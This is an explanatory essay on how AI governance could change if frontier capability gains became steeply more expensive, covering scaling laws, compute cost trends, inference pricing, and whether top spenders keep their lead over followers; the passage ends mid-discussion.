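# What would happen to AI governance if frontier capability gains became steeply more expensive

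## What does it mean for capability gains to become steeply more expensive?

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model, or the chips that supply it. For several years, developers have built their most capable ("frontier") models largely by buying more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Few companies can afford this. Parts of AI policy depend on there being so few, because officials can monitor a handful of enormous training runs more easily than thousands of small ones.

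If each further gain in capability took far more compute than the last, the cost of frontier models would climb much faster. That could change how many companies stay at the frontier, which models the law covers, how much a ban on chip exports achieves, and whether freely downloadable models keep up. But "more expensive" is ambiguous here, because each gain already costs more than the one before it, and last year's level of performance gets cheaper even as the newest model gets more expensive.

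### Compute, training and loss

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. 10^26 FLOP is one hundred trillion trillion of these operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the total for a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by this formula.

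Most of that work traditionally happens in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards outputs that score well. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, and it uses compute every time someone asks a question.

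Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.8 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a guess among six equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity is then about six, which is the same measure on another scale.

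### Marginal cost already rises

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, along a power law. The form in common use today adds a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, because even an ideal model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will pick next. More compute can reduce only the remainder, L − E, which is called the reducible loss. The constant A sets how large the reducible loss is at a given amount of compute, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

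Halving that gap means halving C^(−α), so compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). That factor is about a thousand (2^10) if α = 0.1 and about a million (2^20) if α = 0.05. Halving α squares the factor, so a small error in α greatly changes the estimated compute.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the million-fold figure to argue that AI scales "extraordinarily" badly. His exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curve with no floor, so the figure refers to halving the total loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Fits that include a floor are a better guide to reducible loss than the better-known million-fold figure, and they give smaller factors. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use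 L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, under which halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla data and corrected an error in the original. They got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, which combine into a compute exponent of about 0.18 and a factor nearer 50.

Even on the gentler curve, each gain takes more compute than the last. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss in the *Meek Models* formula by 0.061. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.043, and the one after that by 0.030. Each step uses ten times as much compute for 70% of the previous improvement, so the compute needed per unit of improvement rises about fourteenfold per step. The marginal compute needed to lower the loss is C / (α(L − E)), which rises because C grows while L − E shrinks.

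CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the same pattern in dollars in 2023. With a computing budget of $10 million, AI-written programs had a pass rate of about 65%. The rate rose to about 75% at $100 million, and was projected to reach 80% at $1 billion and only 90% at $1 trillion. Each extra percentage point cost about $9 million between the first two budgets and would cost about $100 billion between the last two. But record pass rates were already higher than all of these, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

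The formula is a local empirical model, not a theorem, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, and its slope can differ between experimental regimes. Loss is also only one measure of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has to get every step in a chain right. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, the paper's formula gives it an even chance of finishing a chain of about 34 steps. At 99%, the chain is about 69 steps long. The same improvement is one percentage point on a test of single steps and a doubling on a test of long tasks, so the cost of a "capability step" depends on what counts as one.

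### The scenario as a ratio

Each capability gain already costs more than the last under the ordinary scaling law, so the scenario must mean something more than that. Suppose the next capability step needs k times as much compute as the last one, with algorithms held fixed. By the time a developer takes that step, compute has become cheaper, and better algorithmic efficiency means that training needs less of it to reach a given result. If these improvements together cut the cost of a given result by a factor of g, spending per step grows by a factor of k/g, and the scenario can be described in terms of this ratio.

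Each step costs 2.5 times as much as the one before if k = 10 and g = 4, 7.5 times as much if k = 30 and g = 4, and 5 times as much if k = 10 and g = 2.

A value of 4 for g is roughly a year's progress. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times more compute per dollar and algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times more effective, for a combined gain of 3.9 times. The first case is also close to the current trend. Ord, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, puts the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a base year) at about twelvefold a year. "Steeply more expensive" properly describes the other two cases, where spending has to grow five- or sevenfold for a step that used to require a two- or threefold increase.

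The ratio depends on time, because g grows the longer a developer waits. At 3.9-fold a year, a company could take a tenfold step after about 20 months, and a thirtyfold step after two and a half years, without raising its budget. Steep costs can therefore lead to delay instead of higher spending, so slower releases and flat budgets might also be signs that capability gains have become steeply more expensive.

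Better algorithms and better chips both contribute to g, but algorithms reduce the FLOP in a training run, while chips reduce only the price of each FLOP. In the first case, with a year between steps, the developer's FLOP count rises about 3.6-fold while its spending rises about 2.5-fold. Growth will therefore look faster under a law that counts FLOP than in accounts kept in dollars.

### Three ways it could happen

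*Returns to scale worsen.* In this case, k rises. A small fall in the exponent would be enough to make gains steeply more expensive. If it fell from 0.155 to about 0.105, a gain that used to need ten times the compute would need thirty times. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their own results at larger sizes, and Ord reads the bend in their chart as a sign that returns are worse than a power law. The bend is weaker evidence than it looks, because any curve with a floor under it bends on a chart of that kind. Ord makes a better argument in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), where he distinguishes the official scaling laws, on which he is neutral, from the practice of adding chips to get useful abilities. Adding chips can become less effective even if the scaling laws hold, for instance because developers run out of high-quality text. He also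 thinks that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on this are thin, and that methods have probably improved a lot since the early reasoning models.

*Efficiency progress slows.* In this case k stays constant and g falls. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) treats this as the main hazard because, when returns diminish, only repeated efficiency gains keep the next step affordable. Algorithmic progress still looks fast for now. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put it at around 3–4x a year. If hardware keeps improving at its usual pace, algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 1.4x a year before g fell to 2.

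*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It reports experiments that removed modern components from a small model, one by one and together, to measure how much compute they saved. The savings came to less than tenfold, and other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the gains the paper could account for came from two changes that improve efficiency more in larger training runs, chiefly the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large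 runs are extrapolations. If they are right, k and g are linked, because part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms is a by-product of growing budgets, and g would also fall if budgets stalled.

*The cost moves from training to use.* According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra compute at the time of use, where "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before answering. A developer can spread training costs over all its customers. A $500 million training run adds 50 cents to each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and five cents if it gives ten billion. But a hard question that needs a dollar of inference costs a dollar every time it is answered. Epoch AI accepts this but doubts that the burden will last, because the inference cost of any given capability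 falls quickly. In this version, training budgets might barely change while the best performance went to whoever could pay the most per question.

### The frontier and everything behind it

Frontier cost is the cost of training the most capable new model. The cost of a fixed capability is the cost, at a given date, of reaching or running a level of performance that someone has already achieved. Over one step, frontier cost changes by a factor of k/g. The cost of matching the old frontier changes by a factor of 1/g, because chips and algorithms have improved while the target has stayed the same. When g is greater than 1 and less than k, frontier cost rises while the cost of matching the old frontier falls.

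Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the two sides as a performance effect, by which a given budget buys a better model, and an access effect, by which more people can afford a given model. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Running costs can fall just as fast. Lu cites a 280-fold drop in two years in the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, also makes it cheaper to match existing capabilities. It doesn't help whoever is in front, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

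The table starts from an invented frontier model that costs $500 million to train and takes three steps forward.

| Case | Frontier cost after one step | Frontier cost after three steps | Cost of matching the original model after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, g = 4 | $1.25 billion | $7.8 billion | $7.8 million |
| k = 30, g = 4 | $3.75 billion | $211 billion | $7.8 million |
| k = 10, g = 2 | $2.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $62.5 million |

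Both of the steep cases make frontier training too expensive for nearly everyone, so soaring training costs alone are not enough to tell which one has occurred. If returns to scale worsen, older capabilities spread as fast as before, and a company of modest size can rebuild the original model for $7.8 million. If efficiency progress slows instead, rebuilding that model still costs eight times as much.

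The difference matters for governance because many rules use compute as a stand-in for capability. Officials can count chips and FLOP before there is a model to test. A law may therefore apply its duties only above a threshold of training compute, and export controls may ration chips. The stand-in works as long as dangerous abilities need large training runs. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to meet such abilities first and others to reach them later for less money, possibly with training runs too small for any threshold to catch. Worsening returns at the frontier would not stop these abilities from spreading, but slower algorithmic progress would delay it. If the extra cost moved to inference, a count of training compute would miss much of what made the best systems capable. Open-weight models would speed up the spread further, because anyone can download and run their trained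 parameters without paying for the original training.

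## Are frontier gains in fact becoming more expensive?

The scenario requires the cost of each capability step relative to the last (the ratio k/g) to rise above its old level. Public evidence up to December 2026 doesn't show this happening for training, and is more mixed for the cost of running the best models on long tasks.

The ideal evidence would compare each model's capability with everything its developer spent to produce it, but no developer publishes that. Outsiders have to rely on estimates of training costs, two companies' loss curves, test scores and prices.

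### Training budgets are growing at about the old pace

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The 3.5-fold growth for frontier language models since 2020 is higher, but the two figures cover different years and different sets of models, so the gap is poor evidence that cost growth has sped up. Growth in compute would also account for the 3.5-fold figure. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, using five times the compute costs roughly 3.5 times as much.

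The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and projects runs of $1–10 billion. These projected costs are roughly what the existing trend would produce. A $500 million budget growing 3.5-fold a year reaches $1.75 billion after one year and about $6 billion after two. At 2.4-fold a year, it passes $1 billion within a year and reaches $10 billion in about three and a half years.

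A bigger weakness of these estimates is that a training run is only part of what a new model costs. Developers also pay for failed runs, thousands of smaller experiments and making training data. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If spending on experiments is growing faster than spending on final runs, the true cost of each gain could be rising steeply while published training costs look normal, and no public evidence rules this out.

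### Have returns to scale worsened?

If returns to scale were getting worse, each tenfold increase in compute would bring a smaller improvement than the scaling law predicts. The closest thing to a public test is pretraining loss, which the leading companies kept secret until late 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the figures for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, partly to argue for safety limits based on loss. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. (He is the same Kaplan who led the 2020 scaling-law paper.)

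OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

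The table gives some of the losses that 机器之心 lists, next to each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The two companies used different test data, so one company's losses can't be compared with the other's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
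| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should lower the loss by a smaller amount each year. OpenAI's loss instead fell by increasing amounts, so if its compute grew at a steady rate, returns improved in 2026. But OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis. Without it, the faster fall could come from better methods or from much bigger training runs. The evidence from Anthropic favours better methods, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

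Anthropic's curve also steepened much less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year, with no change from June 2024 to February 2025. From April to the internal model of November 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, a little over twice the earlier pace rather than seven times. Even this overstates the acceleration, because it measures from one model's release date to another's internal date, and companies usually have a model for some time before they release it.

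The difference between the companies fits an explanation that gw (2026) proposed in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once and could use a large stock of chips that it hadn't been able to put into pretraining before. The sharp fall would then be OpenAI catching up with where it should already have been, and would be weak evidence about how fast loss will fall in 2027. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". Anthropic's gentler curve is consistent with it.

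The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may be another problem, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they should compared with GPT-4. That could explain some of the flat stretch, though not the fall in 2026. The test also covers only code, so a developer could lower this loss by adding more code to its training data without making the model much better at anything else.

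Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and it would be surprising if all of it were, since two companies found falling losses on different data. At the very least, more effort still improves pretraining, though many people suspected it no longer did when GPT-4.5 disappointed them in 2025.

### Capability has sped up less than loss

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what determines the index scores in the table, and neither number can be converted into the other. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but the index score rose 22 points from GPT-4o (127) to o3 (149), while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose another 27 points while loss fell by 0.141.

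The index has been rising faster since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has climbed by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time.

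If training budgets grew 3.5-fold a year throughout, a gain on the index that used to take two years and a twelvefold increase in spending would now take about one year and a 3.5-fold increase. That is evidence against worsening returns, but it assumes that budgets did grow that steadily and that an index point represents the same gain at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The tests also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several of the four capability measures it examined, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

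The acceleration may also be less general than it looks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. Nostalgebraist suggests that each company may have sped up once, when it learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the faster trend would not show that returns to older methods had improved, and developers would need another new method to speed up again.

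Capability growth seems to have sped up again in 2026, but by much less than the fall in loss. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis put the speed-up in OpenAI's loss at between four- and tenfold, and found no speed-up of that size in the capability index. A rough calculation also suggests a smaller speed-up. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version eleven months later. That is a gain of 24 points, or almost 27 a year, which is nearly twice the earlier rate of 14. The two versions differ by at most about three points for the older models that appear on both.

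This suggests that frontier gains are not stalling, but also that the loss curves exaggerate how much cheaper the gains have become. Loss fell seven times as fast as before, while test scores rose at most twice as fast, and perhaps less than that, because the splice between the two indexes is rough.

### Reinforcement learning could be where returns are worst

The best argument for worsening returns concerns reinforcement learning, which produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025. Ord bases it on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot test scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores rose in both charts, but the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement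 learning compute.

One plausible reason for such a poor return is that reinforcement learning gives the model less feedback per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, each guess is checked against the next word in the text, so the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single grade, and that grade doesn't identify which tokens were mistakes. As the tasks get longer, the model learns less from each unit of compute.

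Ord adds that the early growth of reinforcement learning looked cheap because it started so small. Suppose it begins at 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. Increasing it tenfold again brings it level with pretraining and adds 82% to the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer could afford the first two increases, but k, as used earlier, would jump suddenly at the third.

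If reinforcement learning had reached this limit by 2026 and nothing else had improved, the capability index should have flattened. Instead, it rose faster. But pretraining improved in the same year, which may have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning, and public scores don't show the two effects separately. Ord's slope also comes from one company's first reasoning model, and methods have changed since.

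So there is no sign of worsening returns in pretraining. In reinforcement learning they are plausible, but the evidence is old and thin.

### Has efficiency progress slowed?

Costs could also become steep if g falls. Progress in algorithms, at least, looks strong. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that algorithmic progress has become the main source of capability growth over the past few years, so a model's training compute is now a much worse guide to its abilities than its loss. Kaplan is not neutral, since his company is arguing about how to regulate AI, but he can see figures that outsiders can't.

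An outside test gives a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the 3–4x a year in the estimates described earlier. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

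The test doesn't show that progress has slowed, though. Patel and Han could use only public recipes and data, and the companies have better ones. Their largest model also used only about a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run, and many improvements only help much in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25, so an experiment on small models would show almost none of that gain.

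Such gains also depend on budgets continuing to grow, but Davidson thinks this effect is small in practice. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, when their training runs haven't grown much, so budget growth contributes little to the rates they observe. He also says that companies would have to publish more data before anyone could check this.

Collecting, filtering and writing better training text takes money and often a good deal of compute, none of which counts towards the FLOP of the final training run. If most of the improvement in efficiency comes from data, some of the apparent savings are costs that have moved to another part of the budget.

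Hardware gives more reason for concern, because training compute is growing faster than chip production and can't do so for long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips needed for the largest run would double every year. A run that took 5% of them would take 80% four years later, leaving very little for customers, experiments or other companies.

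Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expects pretraining to grow more slowly in 2027–2029. If he is right, a tenfold step will take longer, since it takes about 17 months at fivefold growth a year and two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth. The slower releases and long gaps between generations would look like the scenario from outside, but k need not have changed. Algorithms would also keep improving during the longer wait, so each step might cost less than before.

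Scarcity would matter more if it raised the price of chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks compute prices might already be trending up in 2026, as they would if algorithms were improving rapidly compared with the supply of chips. If compute stopped getting cheaper while algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, g would fall from 3.9 to 2.8, and a tenfold step taken after a year would cost 3.6 times as much as the previous one instead of 2.6 times. That is well short of the fivefold increase in the steep case, where g falls to 2. Without a slowdown in algorithms, g would fall that far only if compute prices kept rising by about 40% a year.

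Hardware is the only one of the two parts of g that shows any sign of slowing. On present evidence, a hardware slowdown would delay frontier gains somewhat and make them somewhat more expensive.

### Has the cost moved from training to use?

Reasoning models give better results with more inference, and so do AI agents, which may work for hours on one task. The strongest evidence both for and against rising costs comes from this use of inference.

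Ord calculated an hourly cost for AI agents by dividing the cost of an agent's work on a task by the time a person would need for it. If the cost of a task tripled whenever its length doubled, the hourly cost would rise by half with each doubling and be more than seven times higher after five. On limited data, Ord found that hourly costs rose as agents took on longer tasks, and for some models they were already close to human wages. Part of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete may therefore come from spending more on each attempt.

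METR has its own measure, the expenditure horizon, of when an agent becomes more expensive than a person. The technology news site The Decoder points out that METR's paper doesn't include models released since, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that Opus 5 doubles its predecessor's performance on one test, Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task, and that it reaches similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average. If so, the cost per task fell as performance rose, the opposite of Ord's pattern. But this is a developer's description of its own product, and it covers only one test.

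The price of reaching older levels of performance has collapsed. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. An OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

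Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In that case, some of the early fall comes from lower profit margins and not from a lower cost of running the model. Investors may also be covering part of the cost, since AI companies lose money while they build the technology, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the summary. Such subsidies may keep prices low, but they can't explain much of the trend. A company that went from charging its full costs to charging a quarter of them would lower its prices fourfold, and the price of those science questions fell more than 700-fold.

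Zhu (2026) found slower price declines in *The Price of Intelligence*, which covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, so that a better model at the same price counts as a price cut, prices roughly halved each year. That is fast by the standards of almost any other industry, but far short of 13-fold. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was rising faster than token prices were dropping.

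The two studies probably disagree so widely in part because they follow different buyers. Roodman's buyer wants last year's score and always switches to the cheapest model that can reach it. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are not the best bargain, and the figure per task reflects the use of models that think for longer. The results also depend heavily on how quality is measured. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the size of the headline figure. Roodman's tests are open to the same sort of leak, which would make a small model that has seen the questions look like much better value than it is.

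How long an expensive ability stays expensive depends on which estimate is right. Suppose a new model can do a job, but only at ten times the most anyone would pay. At Roodman's rate, the price becomes acceptable after about eleven months. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, it takes a little over three years. If the cost per completed task has stopped falling, waiting won't bring the price down.

Roodman's rate may not apply to long tasks, because his tests use short questions with definite answers. Another reader of the summary objected that customers in real work also pay for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that those costs may fall much more slowly. The price studies have the least coverage of the longest tasks, where Ord sees costs rising.

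Ord and Roodman can both be right, because Ord is describing the cost of frontier performance and Roodman is describing how the cost of a given level of performance changes after it is reached. The best performance on the hardest tasks does seem to be increasingly limited to people who can spend heavily on each attempt. Once a level of performance exists, it gets cheaper to run, quickly for questions with short answers and at an unknown rate for work that takes an agent all day. Rising cost per attempt is the only one of the three versions of the scenario that already has reasonable evidence, and for most abilities the high price looks temporary.

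## Would the biggest spenders keep their lead?

If a new ability becomes cheaper over time, the company that paid to reach it first may not keep its lead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (July 2025) argues that the lead eventually shrinks, however fast the company's budget grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written a year later by the same three researchers and two colleagues, argues that whether the lead shrinks depends on how capability is measured.

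### The argument for convergence

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on training. The leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, while the follower never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the follower and 14-fold for the leader. Both train on the same kind of text and follow the same scaling law, with α = 0.155. After t years, the leader's advantage in loss is:

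gap = R × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

R is the reducible loss they both start with, about 0.85. The first term in the brackets is the share of R the follower still has, and the second is the share the leader still has.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
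| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because it cannot exceed the follower's reducible loss, which is approaching zero. The paper sets year 0 at 2017, when $1,000 could pay for a leading model. By year 10, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower but has less than half the advantage it had at the peak. If the leader had frozen its budget at $580,000 in year 5, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

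When returns to scale are worse, a fixed compute advantage gives the leader a smaller lead, but that lead shrinks more slowly. If α = 0.05, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute has 1.4 times the leader's reducible loss (1,000^0.05). When the leader's reducible loss is 0.50, the follower's is 0.71, a gap of 0.21. When the leader's falls to 0.25, the follower's is 0.35 and the gap is 0.10. At 3.9-fold progress a year, that halving takes ten years. If α = 0.155, the follower has 2.9 times the leader's reducible loss, but the gap halves in just over three years.

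The two steep cases described earlier affect the lead differently, assuming the leader's budget still grows 3.57-fold a year. If returns worsen and α falls to 0.105, the gap peaks after 4.9 years, at the same 24% of the starting reducible loss as before. If α stays at 0.155 but chips and algorithms together improve only twofold a year, the gap peaks after 5.3 years at 37%. Slower efficiency progress favors the leader because all of the follower's improvement comes from that progress.

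"Convergence" also overstates what happens in the first decade. The paper calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By that formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak, about 30 in year 10 (still only a sentence or two), and about 220 in year 20.

### Followers may not get all the progress

The model's most favourable assumption for the follower is that it gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest it would gain less, because the biggest improvements helped large training runs most. For runs of around 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. If the follower gained only that much, the gap would peak after 4.6 years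 at 48% of the starting reducible loss, twice as high as in the original model. This test is harsh on the follower, because $1,000 bought about 10^20 FLOP in the original model, 10,000 times more than 10^16.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where better algorithms are useless to anyone without enough compute to exploit them. But it points out that a long compute shortage could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. Steep costs might then help followers in a way one would not predict from the past decade.

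Companies also keep some of their methods secret. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell 50-fold. About half of that improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from shared progress, which an outsider would also have benefited from, and the rest came from company-specific methods. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Leaders seem to be ahead mostly because they spend more, although many of the compute figures for their models are outside estimates and the study leaves out reasoning models.

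Followers can also copy a leader's model by distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A leader can also keep its best model private so that followers can't distil it.

None of this overturns Fogelson and colleagues' finding that, in the long run, a follower converges with the leader on measures like loss as long as some progress is shared. But convergence could take a long time, so the finding is of little help to a regulator who has to act this decade.

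### Test scores have converged, for several possible reasons

Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score of any model with the best score among models priced at $0.50–$1 per million tokens, and found that the gap shrank a great deal. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the result was inconclusive, though the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing. The evidence that capable models become cheap to use is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become cheap to train.

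MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve that levels off near 95%, with each further tenfold increase in compute adding only one or two points. Two models near the top of such a test will get similar scores even if one is much better at things the test leaves out.

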